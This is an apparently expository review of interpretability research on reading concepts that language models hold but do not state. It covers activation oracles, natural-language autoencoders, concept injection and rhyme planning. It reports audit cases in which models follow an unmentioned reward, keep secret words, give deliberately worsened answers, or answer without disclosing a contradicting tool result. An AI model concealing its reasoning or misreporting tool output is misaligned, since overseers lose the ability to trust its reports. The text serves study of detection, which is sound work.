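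An intervention can provide some evidence about such claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the NLA descriptions. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two activations produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction.

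This suggests that the NLA had found something that affected the choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that it need not be a belief, because the added direction could work like an instruction that even numbers are penalised. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Researchers have had some success in reducing confabulation. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded claims a judge could verify from the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. The reward also covers only claims that can be checked against the text, so it may do little for claims about the model's thinking. Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstructor's task. Their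 Flow-NLA models the whole range of activations that fit a description, whereas an ordinary NLA makes a single best estimate. With this change, confabulation grew less during training, and most of the useful information remained.

### Asking questions with an activation oracle

An activation oracle takes a question together with one or more activations and answers in words. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation to the residual stream at its placeholder:

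*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and *v* is the activation being studied. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* so activations from different layers enter at a comparable strength.

The oracle is a copy of the target model trained on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about a conversation in which the assistant was told to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, for example about its sentiment or whether a statement is true. In the largest group, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The researchers know the right answer in every case from the text. They don't have such answers for questions about hidden goals, so an oracle has to generalise from much simpler tasks.

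An activation oracle can sometimes name a concept that the text never mentions. Karvonen and colleagues applied one to models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from such models, and the word did not appear in the prompt. It named the word in 21 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. But *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle trained on secret-keeping models can learn to find the word and still not reveal it.

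An auditor can ask an oracle about a particular suspicion that might never come up in an NLA's output. But the question itself reveals what sort of answer would be plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of asking whether a model has inferred that its user is a Russian speaker, which an oracle could answer by guessing. An unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's output is stronger evidence.

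The researchers trained NLA verbalisers further to answer questions, and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. In a test on answers that a model had deliberately made worse, asking why the assistant had given its answer produced different results from asking whether it had acted out of ethical concern. These question-answering oracles also confidently made things up. Given a case about bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than those of NLAs, because an oracle can fit them to the question. Training on a single narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse.

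Other oracles have similar faults. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle 77 questions about a model's reasoning, and a judge rated 49 per cent of the answers as vague or generic. The specific answers were often wrong. For example, when the model was working on circular arrangements of plates, the oracle mentioned the letters of "BANANA".

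Part of the poor performance comes from the way researchers score the answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any question. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, an oracle's accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than chance. But the relative scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues also asked the same question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 per cent, but only a fifth of the cases still had an answer.

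When an oracle gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it misread the activation or misused what it read. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a second model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. This recovered more of the text's content than earlier methods and invented fewer details in the examples studied. But the first model learns to reproduce the input text, which an auditor usually already has.

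### Comparison with the input text

Activations contain so much information about the text that a describer can often recover the text and reason from that, a shortcut known as text inversion. Its statements may then be correct without revealing anything about how the target model processed the text. One control is to give a language model the text without the activations.

Many early tests fail this control. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two forerunners of current oracles on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1, the better method answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly, the same share as Llama 3.1 given only the text. With Ministral, the model given only the text did better, at 68 per cent against 61.

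Li and colleagues then trained a target model on invented facts about invented people and used prompts that didn't state those facts. Neither method recovered any of the facts. When they trained the describer on the facts instead, it reported them with an accuracy of 12 to 50 per cent, depending on the method and the type of fact. These answers were supposed to describe the target's knowledge but came from the describer's own training. The risk of this error is greatest when both models have learned the same things, as they have when one starts as a copy of the other.

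Later oracles do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of this test, with invented people but ordinary facts such as a favourite food. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5 per cent without training to 14 per cent with it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The prompt gave only a person's name, so the oracles must have extracted some information that the target model had learned in training.

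Jakkli and colleagues used a stricter control that kept the words near the activation the same while changing the model's situation. They gave a model math problems that were either complete or missing a necessary piece of information. They then took 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning that could occur in either case, such as "No, because it's a". The oracle gave the same answer in both cases for 53 of the phrases, and it never correctly detected that information was missing. Short phrases may be an unfair test. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. The oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with activations from only the last token, and 2.10 with activations from the last 50. The second score is still low, but it is higher than the target model's score when it read the full text.

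Whether NLA descriptions add anything to the original document depends on who reads them. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With nearly all of the 32 phrasings tested, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the document alone than Qwen was with either. So a good reader could have worked out everything the descriptions revealed about the writers. But auditors need to know what a model's activations hold, and no reader could have learned from the document that Qwen's held this information.

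Denamganaï makes a similar point more generally: access to activations can help only with questions that the transcript leaves open, and it may not help even then. One such question is whether a model would have behaved differently with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, predicted this no better than was possible from the transcript alone. Their own attempts to improve NLAs also did not make them better at recognising when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

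The best evidence that NLAs can add something comes from an investigation at Anthropic. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on five such transcripts. In each, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the NLA's descriptions well before the model began to use it, and other foreign languages hardly appeared. In the Russian case, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the model reached the word "vodka" in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

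## Concepts held in mind while writing about something else

A model can hold a concept in its activations when asked to, even while writing about something unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They applied the J-lens at "ook", the middle token of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. In some middle layers, the readout included "fruit", "thinking", "imagine" and "focused", which describe the side task in general terms. In the last few layers, it switched, as usual, to the next token, "edly".

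In a second version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while it copied the same sentence. The readout at "ook" showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. This is better evidence of silent work than the citrus example, because a loose association with "citrus" in the prompt could produce "orange", while the model has to subtract 2 from 9 to get "seven".

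Gurnee and colleagues then ran both tasks many times on several Claude models, telling the model to think about the target, telling it to ignore the target, or giving neither instruction. With neither instruction, the target almost never appeared in the readout. When the model was told to think about the target, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and this share tended to be larger in larger models. When the model was told to ignore the target, it appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but still more often than with neither instruction.

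Asking a model to imagine that a text has some property seems to add a word for that property to the activations without changing how the model represents the text. In one experiment, the researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and asked it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens readout, but the output of a linear probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed. They found the same when they asked the model to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense, a noun as a verb, or a lowercase word in capitals. Text that really had the property shifted the probes' output by three to six standard deviations, while the instruction shifted it by about one at most. So when "Python" appears in a readout, the model may be reading Python code or only imagining it.

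### Forbidden thoughts

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that trying not to think of a white bear can make the thought more frequent. Gurnee and colleagues tested a language model for a similar effect using 30 famous names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and 10 common nouns. They told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about one of these concepts. It copied the sentence perfectly every time, but the forbidden concept appeared among the top five words of the readout at some point in nearly every trial, and the base model was no better at suppressing it.

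Words beginning with "fail" also appeared, in 93 per cent of the trained assistant's trials and 17 per cent of the base model's. "Damn" appeared in 82 per cent and 30 per cent respectively. Neither appeared in either model when the models were told to think about the concept.

The researchers suggest only tentatively that the assistant notices its own failure. The words could be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure. The data can't show which, because the concept appeared in nearly every trial and left almost no successful suppressions for comparison.

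When Gurnee and colleagues only mentioned a concept in the prompt, it appeared in the readout almost as often as when they told the model to focus on it. Forbidding the thought ("whatever you do, do not think about X") gave about the same rate as a mention alone, so the forbidden concept appears mainly because the prompt contains it. In every model, calling the concept irrelevant to the task brought the rate well below that of a mention alone.

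*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, found a clearer effect of telling a model not to think about a concept. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write an unrelated sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a word such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the activations matched the concept direction for that word. The match was weaker when the model was told not to think about the word, but still slightly above zero. The two results are compatible because Gurnee and colleagues counted a hit whenever the concept ranked first at any layer and position, which can happen even when the concept is weaker on average.

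Lindsey also found that promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling it to. The suggested explanation for why the word appears in the activations at all is that some attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, probably attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately and bring along traces of whatever the prompt contained.

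*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) studied a slightly different prohibition, on mentioning a concept, in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. It used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and 136 writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment. Each task had a plain version and four others that instructed the model to include the concept, not to mention it, to avoid a paraphrase of it, or to avoid something unrelated. Linear probes for the concepts worked well on held-out prompts, with average AUCs of 0.86 to 0.92 depending on the tokens probed.

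When the probes read an average over all tokens, the effect was largest at layer 1. The mean score there was 0.16 for the plain prompt, 0.79 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.76 when the prompt asked for it. But the average includes the instruction, so the probe may be responding only to the words "white bear". At the last token alone, the largest gap was between 0.39 for the plain prompt and 0.67 for the prohibition, and it shrank in deeper layers. The paraphrase version also raised the scores without naming the concept, but a phrase like "large white mammal living in arctic regions" is enough to evoke a polar bear.

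Across the study, the concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when it was absent from the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore don't claim a full white bear effect, which would require a prohibition to activate the concept more than a request does. Text written under a prohibition was slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text from plain prompts (an effect size of 0.23 standard deviations). After an instruction not to mention self-harm, for example, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. These results are correlational, so they don't show whether the model needs the lingering concept to obey.

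### Using a concept to avoid it

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that a language model sometimes represents a concept while writing about something else. They wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country described or to name a different one. They kept the 63 items on which it did both reliably, then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept, in this example "France".

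Removing the "France" vector in the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as expected. Removing it in the earlier layers of the J-space's useful range barely affected the naming task, but made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" when it was supposed to name somewhere else. Removing the vector of another concept from the same category had a smaller effect. The model apparently uses the early representation to check what it must not say.

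A suspicious word in a readout may be part of how a model follows a rule. Companies often give their assistants long lists of things not to do, and any item on the list could show up in the activations of a model that complies. An auditor needs to read the whole prompt, including instructions hidden from the user, before treating a word as unmentioned.

The auditor's own questions cause the same problem. Asking a model whether it wants reward puts "reward" into the context, and every later activation may carry it. Avoiding the word isn't always enough, as the questions about line length showed. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the part of speech of a passage's next word, the lens listed "adjective" or a variant of it at three positions in the passage. When they asked for the next word itself, the model gave an adjective, but the lens never listed the term.

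Readings are easiest to interpret when the prompt neither names nor hints at the suspected concept, as with the multiplication question that the researchers gave to the reward-seeking model. Where no such prompt is possible, an auditor could compare the readout with one from a second prompt that mentions the concept neutrally. An auditor who compared it only with the readout from a prompt that omits the concept would mistake the effect of a mention for a sign of intent.

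### Unspoken objections

Some unmentioned concepts look more like reactions to the model's own answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food costs low. Where it had a clear preference, they wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other option. Immediately after "Option A" or "Option B", the capitalised word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout. It was much weaker in the base model, and also when they forced the assistant to pick the option it preferred, to state a factual error, or to make a choice that contradicted another person's views. Words such as "false" and "despite" were less specific, since they also appeared in the last two cases.

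The model's text contained no such objection. In 88 per cent of cases it argued for the option it had rejected, and in 11 per cent it ended its turn. In the remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. By contrast, when the forced answer was a factual error or the wrong choice for another person, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time, and in nearly all other cases it corrected itself or stopped.

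Gurnee and colleagues interpret "BUT" as an internal objection that the model does not voice. The data also fit a weaker interpretation, in which "BUT" could be a likely continuation of the sentence that later layers outweigh. The researchers observed the word without removing it, so there is no evidence that it affects anything the model does. Still, an auditor with only the text would see a competent argument for one option and could easily assume that the model favoured it.

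Gurnee and colleagues found a related signal when they instructed Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, including a cynic, a demon and a poet. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The same happened in long conversations where the assistant had drifted out of character, but not when the instructions identified it as Claude, and never in the base model. An auditor looking for signs that a model represents a test as fictional would first have to rule out ordinary role-play.

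### How much fits at once

The lists of words described earlier gave a rough estimate of capacity. About six unrelated words appeared in the readout at once, but when the words belonged to a single 80-word category, nearly all of them appeared. The figure of six counts words across all the layers where the J-space has meaningful contents. In a single layer, Gurnee and colleagues found only one or two unrelated words at a time.

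A new topic quickly replaces the old one in the readout. After a list of eight animals, a single colour word filled the readout with colours and removed most of the animals. But when the category stayed the same, words remained in the readout long after the model had read them. The limit seems to apply more to the number of separate topics than to the number of words.

The researchers also asked the model to concentrate on two things while it copied the sentence about the painting. With citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at the token "ook". With citrus fruits and 3² − 2, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on". Over many trials with two concepts, when one was present at a token, the other was too 46 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts. For a concept and a sum, the figure was 9 per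 cent, against 29 per cent in the control. Competition from the concept also made the sum's answer appear less often, in 72 per cent of trials instead of 95.

A concept missing at one token may therefore be present at the next, or a harder task may have temporarily displaced it. In either case, an auditor who reads only one position in one layer could miss it.

### Asking the model what it has in mind

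Asking the model would be simpler, but it could invent a plausible answer, so Lindsey used concept injection, where the right answer is known. Lindsey made concept directions for 50 words by the "Tell me about" method that Gurnee and colleagues later used. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject thoughts, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added one of the directions to the residual stream while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before writing anything from which it could infer the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

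Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Other Claude models generally did worse. With no injection, the released models made no false reports in 100 trials. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards "yes" as the explanation. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey trusts only the detection and the name of the concept. Other details the model gives, such as a claim that the thought stands out unnaturally, may be confabulation.

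In another test, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an out-of-place word such as "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations before the forced answer, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and make up a reason for it. So its claim about intent depended on its earlier activations.

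The model's reports in the experiment where Gurnee and colleagues injected "lightning" seem to draw on whatever is in the J-space, even concepts that were not injected. When they injected no concept and made the model begin by claiming that it had detected a thought, it was most likely to name "elephant", which was already in the lens readout while the model was reading the question. They also switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads in the J-space's layers that were best at passing its contents between tokens. The model then reported injected concepts in 9 per cent of trials instead of 54, while switching off random heads did not lower the rate.

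### Mixed replications

Results on open models vary widely. One independent attempt on Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model from Meta, produced no successes in 400 trials and no false reports in 80 controls. The model wrote normally at low strengths without naming the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of gibberish. The attempt tested only two concepts, "love" and text in capitals, on a compressed copy of the model.

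Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, it detected between 4 and 32 per cent of injections and named the right concept in 1 to 13 per cent, counting only coherent answers. The rates were highest at a fairly early layer and lowest at later ones. The failed attempt used injections only in the second half of the model, so its result of zero was probably due as much to those settings as to Llama.

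The models were better at detecting an injection than at identifying the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B, the other model that Lederman and Mahowald tested, named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is, and that the injected concept helps the guess by making its own name more likely.

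The control questions also call for caution. At a setting where detection worked well, injections led Qwen to say that it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of coherent trials. In 16 per cent, it answered "yes" when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often to the real question, so a bias toward "yes" doesn't explain everything at that setting. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

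A model may also detect an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during one turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked about them in the next turn. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document on how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The logit lens showed "yes" at close to 100 per cent a few layers before the end, then dropping steeply in the final two or three.

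Yet the best accuracy in that study, 84 per cent, came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. In a larger Llama model, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. An auditor could not know in advance which wording to use, and could conclude very little from a "no".

### Anomalies and introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the broadest criticism in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that these tests may show only that models detect that something is unusual. They added a condition with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B passed the usual test, with few false reports and a fair rate of detection, but it also reported an injected thought when only the prompt was strange. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, it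 did little better than chance. Gemma-3-27B also failed to distinguish the two manipulations.

Singh and colleagues found a similar flaw in tests where a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did about as well, so the task doesn't require access to the activations. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the text, the accuracy of the two Llama models they tested fell close to what they would get by always guessing the most common label.

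They also object on conceptual grounds that a model uses its activations to judge whether a review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. In their view, introspection in the strong sense needs a separate process that monitors the first one, and behaviour alone can't establish that it exists. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for such a process inside Gemma-3-27B. According to Singh and colleagues, it identifies a circuit that detects anomalies and shows that adding one general-purpose direction makes the model report injections much more often, with little change to the underlying computation. How often a model reports injections therefore depends partly on something other than what it detects.

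To use such reports, an auditor needs to know where a concept came from, but can leave the definition of introspection open. If a model reports noticing a thought about reward, the thought could have come from the prompt, the question or the model's training. The models that Singh and colleagues tested could not reliably tell a strange prompt from a change to their own activations.

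## Plans and intermediate answers that never reach the text

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of the second line before finding a rhyme, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it. Both methods can produce the same text, so the couplet alone doesn't show which one the model used.

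In March 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for the answer in Haiku's activations, as *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and let them trace how one feature affects later ones. Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the words before the rhyme, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers could also inject "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", and get a line that ended in that word.

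*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the same change had no effect at other tokens. In a sample of 25 poems, the injected word appeared in the new line 70 per cent of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either Haiku doesn't always plan or the transcoder misses some of its plans.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA. Its description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, along with invented details. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The NLA's reconstructor then turned both versions into activations. If Δ is the difference between them and *h* is the model's own activation at the line break, the steering step was:

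*h* → *h* + α ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. When α was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", and both words were in the edited description, so the added direction may have made them more likely in general without changing a plan, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. They also replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5 when they used the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan. In Opus, the plan may matter more at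 another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may lose part of it.

An example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is less open to this objection. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night," and the J-lens listed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations, the ending became "morning light". The swap did not involve the word "morning", so the model must have chosen it to suit an ending it had yet to write. This is only one couplet, but a general push towards the word "light" would not easily explain the change to "morning".

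### Rhymes that can be decoded but have no effect

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether open models represent the coming rhyme at the line break and whether they use it. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the following tokens. In ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The models therefore seem to gather information about the rhyme specifically when a couplet requires it.

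Ma and Rui then ran each model on a couplet with a different rhyme and copied the activation at the line break into the original run. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the model to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, and the rhyme changed only when Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the last word of the first line. In Gemma, the influence moved from that word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads carried about 90 per cent of the effect. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, so the 63 per cent figure is imprecise, but the difference between the two positions in Qwen and Llama is clear.

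Ma and Rui suggest that the line break in Qwen3-32B may attend to the rhyming word and pick up its sound, but that nothing later reads the sound from that position. An auditor who probed the model at the line break would find the rhyme and might conclude instead that the model was following a plan stored there.

The evidence for planning is even weaker in smaller models. Jacopin first reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had a planning position like Haiku's, but corrected this in July 2026. The line break had no causal effect in either model. The effect came from the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, where a model needs only to choose its next word. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the line about the carrot. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit"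 affected the output only at the final step.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

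Steering at the last word is ambiguous evidence of planning, because it may make the model treat the first line as if it ended in a different sound. An improvising model would then change its rhyme too. Maar and colleagues therefore also examined the words in between. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. It produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line led up to that rhyme. In one case, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

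*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found little such planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models towards a new rhyme, but the steered models were equally likely to produce it whether the preceding words came from the steered line or the original one. Steering had therefore not led the models to choose words that set up the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, whereas Maar and colleagues removed it, which may explain part of the disagreement.

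### Unstated steps in recall and arithmetic

In multi-step recall, the unmentioned concept is a middle term the model needs to answer, like "spider" in the question about the animal that spins webs. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the middle term in 50 such questions for a random one from the same category. The model's top-ranked answer matched the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

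In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda considers another way to get this result. Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Suppose the directions for "France" and "Paris" share a component that stands for anything French:

France = French + country

Paris = French + capital

The model could work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the question asks for a capital. Adding the two together would give "Paris" without the model first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. Swapping "France" for "China" would replace the French component with a Chinese one and change the sum to "Beijing", even though the model had never used "France" as an intermediate step. A simpler version of the objection is that the directions for "France" and "Paris" lie close together, so changing one partly changes the other.

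If either explanation were right, swapping the country and swapping the capital should start to work at about the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap in Sonnet 4.5, using trials in which the swaps succeeded. Swapping the middle term (such as the country) took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answer (such as the capital). In the layers between, the model's answer depended more on the middle term than on any early trace of the answer. Nanda thinks this makes both explanations unlikely for Sonnet.

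The objection still applies to Qwen 3.6 27B, because swapping the answer worked at least as well as swapping the middle term. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. If so, the test doesn't show whether Qwen can reason in separate steps, and a successful swap in Qwen is poor evidence of a middle term.

Arithmetic offers a different check because its steps have a fixed order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the lens readout, 21 first ranked top about 71 per cent of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. A loose association between the numbers would not explain why they appeared in the order of the calculation. Interventions showed that each number affected the calculation at the depth where the lens found it. Nanda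 finds this convincing, partly because directions built from average differences in activations, without the lens, pointed to the same layers.

In another test, they had the model choose between A and B. They showed it a series of past choices ending in A, told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. At the final full stop, the lens listed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Exchanging these words between the two prompts reversed the model's choice in both. The prompt mentions both strategies, so only the decision between them is an unmentioned concept. Nanda could think of no good reason for the model to represent that decision at a full stop if it were only predicting the next token.

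Nanda's team may have failed to reproduce the arithmetic and poetry results on Qwen because of experimental error or because the model is weaker. Another possible explanation for the poetry failure is that Qwen 3.6, like its older relative Qwen3-32B, has no planned word at the line break for a swap to change. Ma and Rui found that Qwen3-32B instead goes back to the last word of the first line for its rhyme.

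### A tool that returned the wrong answer

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to examine one case, in which a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt told the model to report results accurately and said that the user could not see the tool's output. The model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

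Based on the text alone, the model could be hiding a result from a user who can't check it. The NLA seemed to support that interpretation, because its description at the token where the model gave its answer mentioned deception and something incorrect.

But these references appeared only at that token. If the model had planned to deceive the user, some sign of the plan should have appeared earlier, as "rabbit" did before the model wrote the line ending in that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model was registering a discrepancy as it wrote the answer. The NLA descriptions also suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later returned to its own result.

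The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it had used the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it used both its own result and the tool's, but gave more weight to its own. This explains the 491 without assuming that the model intended to mislead.

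The graph traces the choice between two numbers, so it explains less about why the model did not tell the user that the tool had returned a different answer. A model could prefer its own answer for innocent reasons and still decide not to mention the tool's. The lack of earlier references to deception is also only weak evidence against a plan to deceive, since an NLA reads a single layer and can miss a concept. The case gives an auditor no good evidence of such a plan, but it doesn't rule one out.

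### "Russian" before "vodka"

The foreign-language replies from early versions of Opus 4.6 show that a concept can appear early and persist without being a plan. In the Russian case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model had formed a persistent representation of the user as a native Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka". If the NLA had been inventing languages at random, it would also have named wrong ones, but it hardly did so in any of the five transcripts.

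Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no plausible cue for "Russian", and this led them to the faulty training data, which paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Guessing the prompt's original language would help a model trained on such pairs predict the reply. "Russian" was therefore probably a learned prediction about the user and the text to come, rather than a sign of a goal.

The causal evidence here differs from that in the rhyming experiments. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt showed only that the model did not need that cue. The researchers did not remove "Russian" from the activations, so the test doesn't show that this representation caused the reply. The best support for their explanation is that it predicted a specific fault in the training data, which they could look for without the NLA.

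### Plans, predictions and associations

Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions for calling a representation of a future word a plan. The representation must cause the model to produce that word later, and it must shape the words that lead up to it. Decoding the word in advance doesn't show that either condition is met. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of the later numbers, although continuing the sequence takes no planning.

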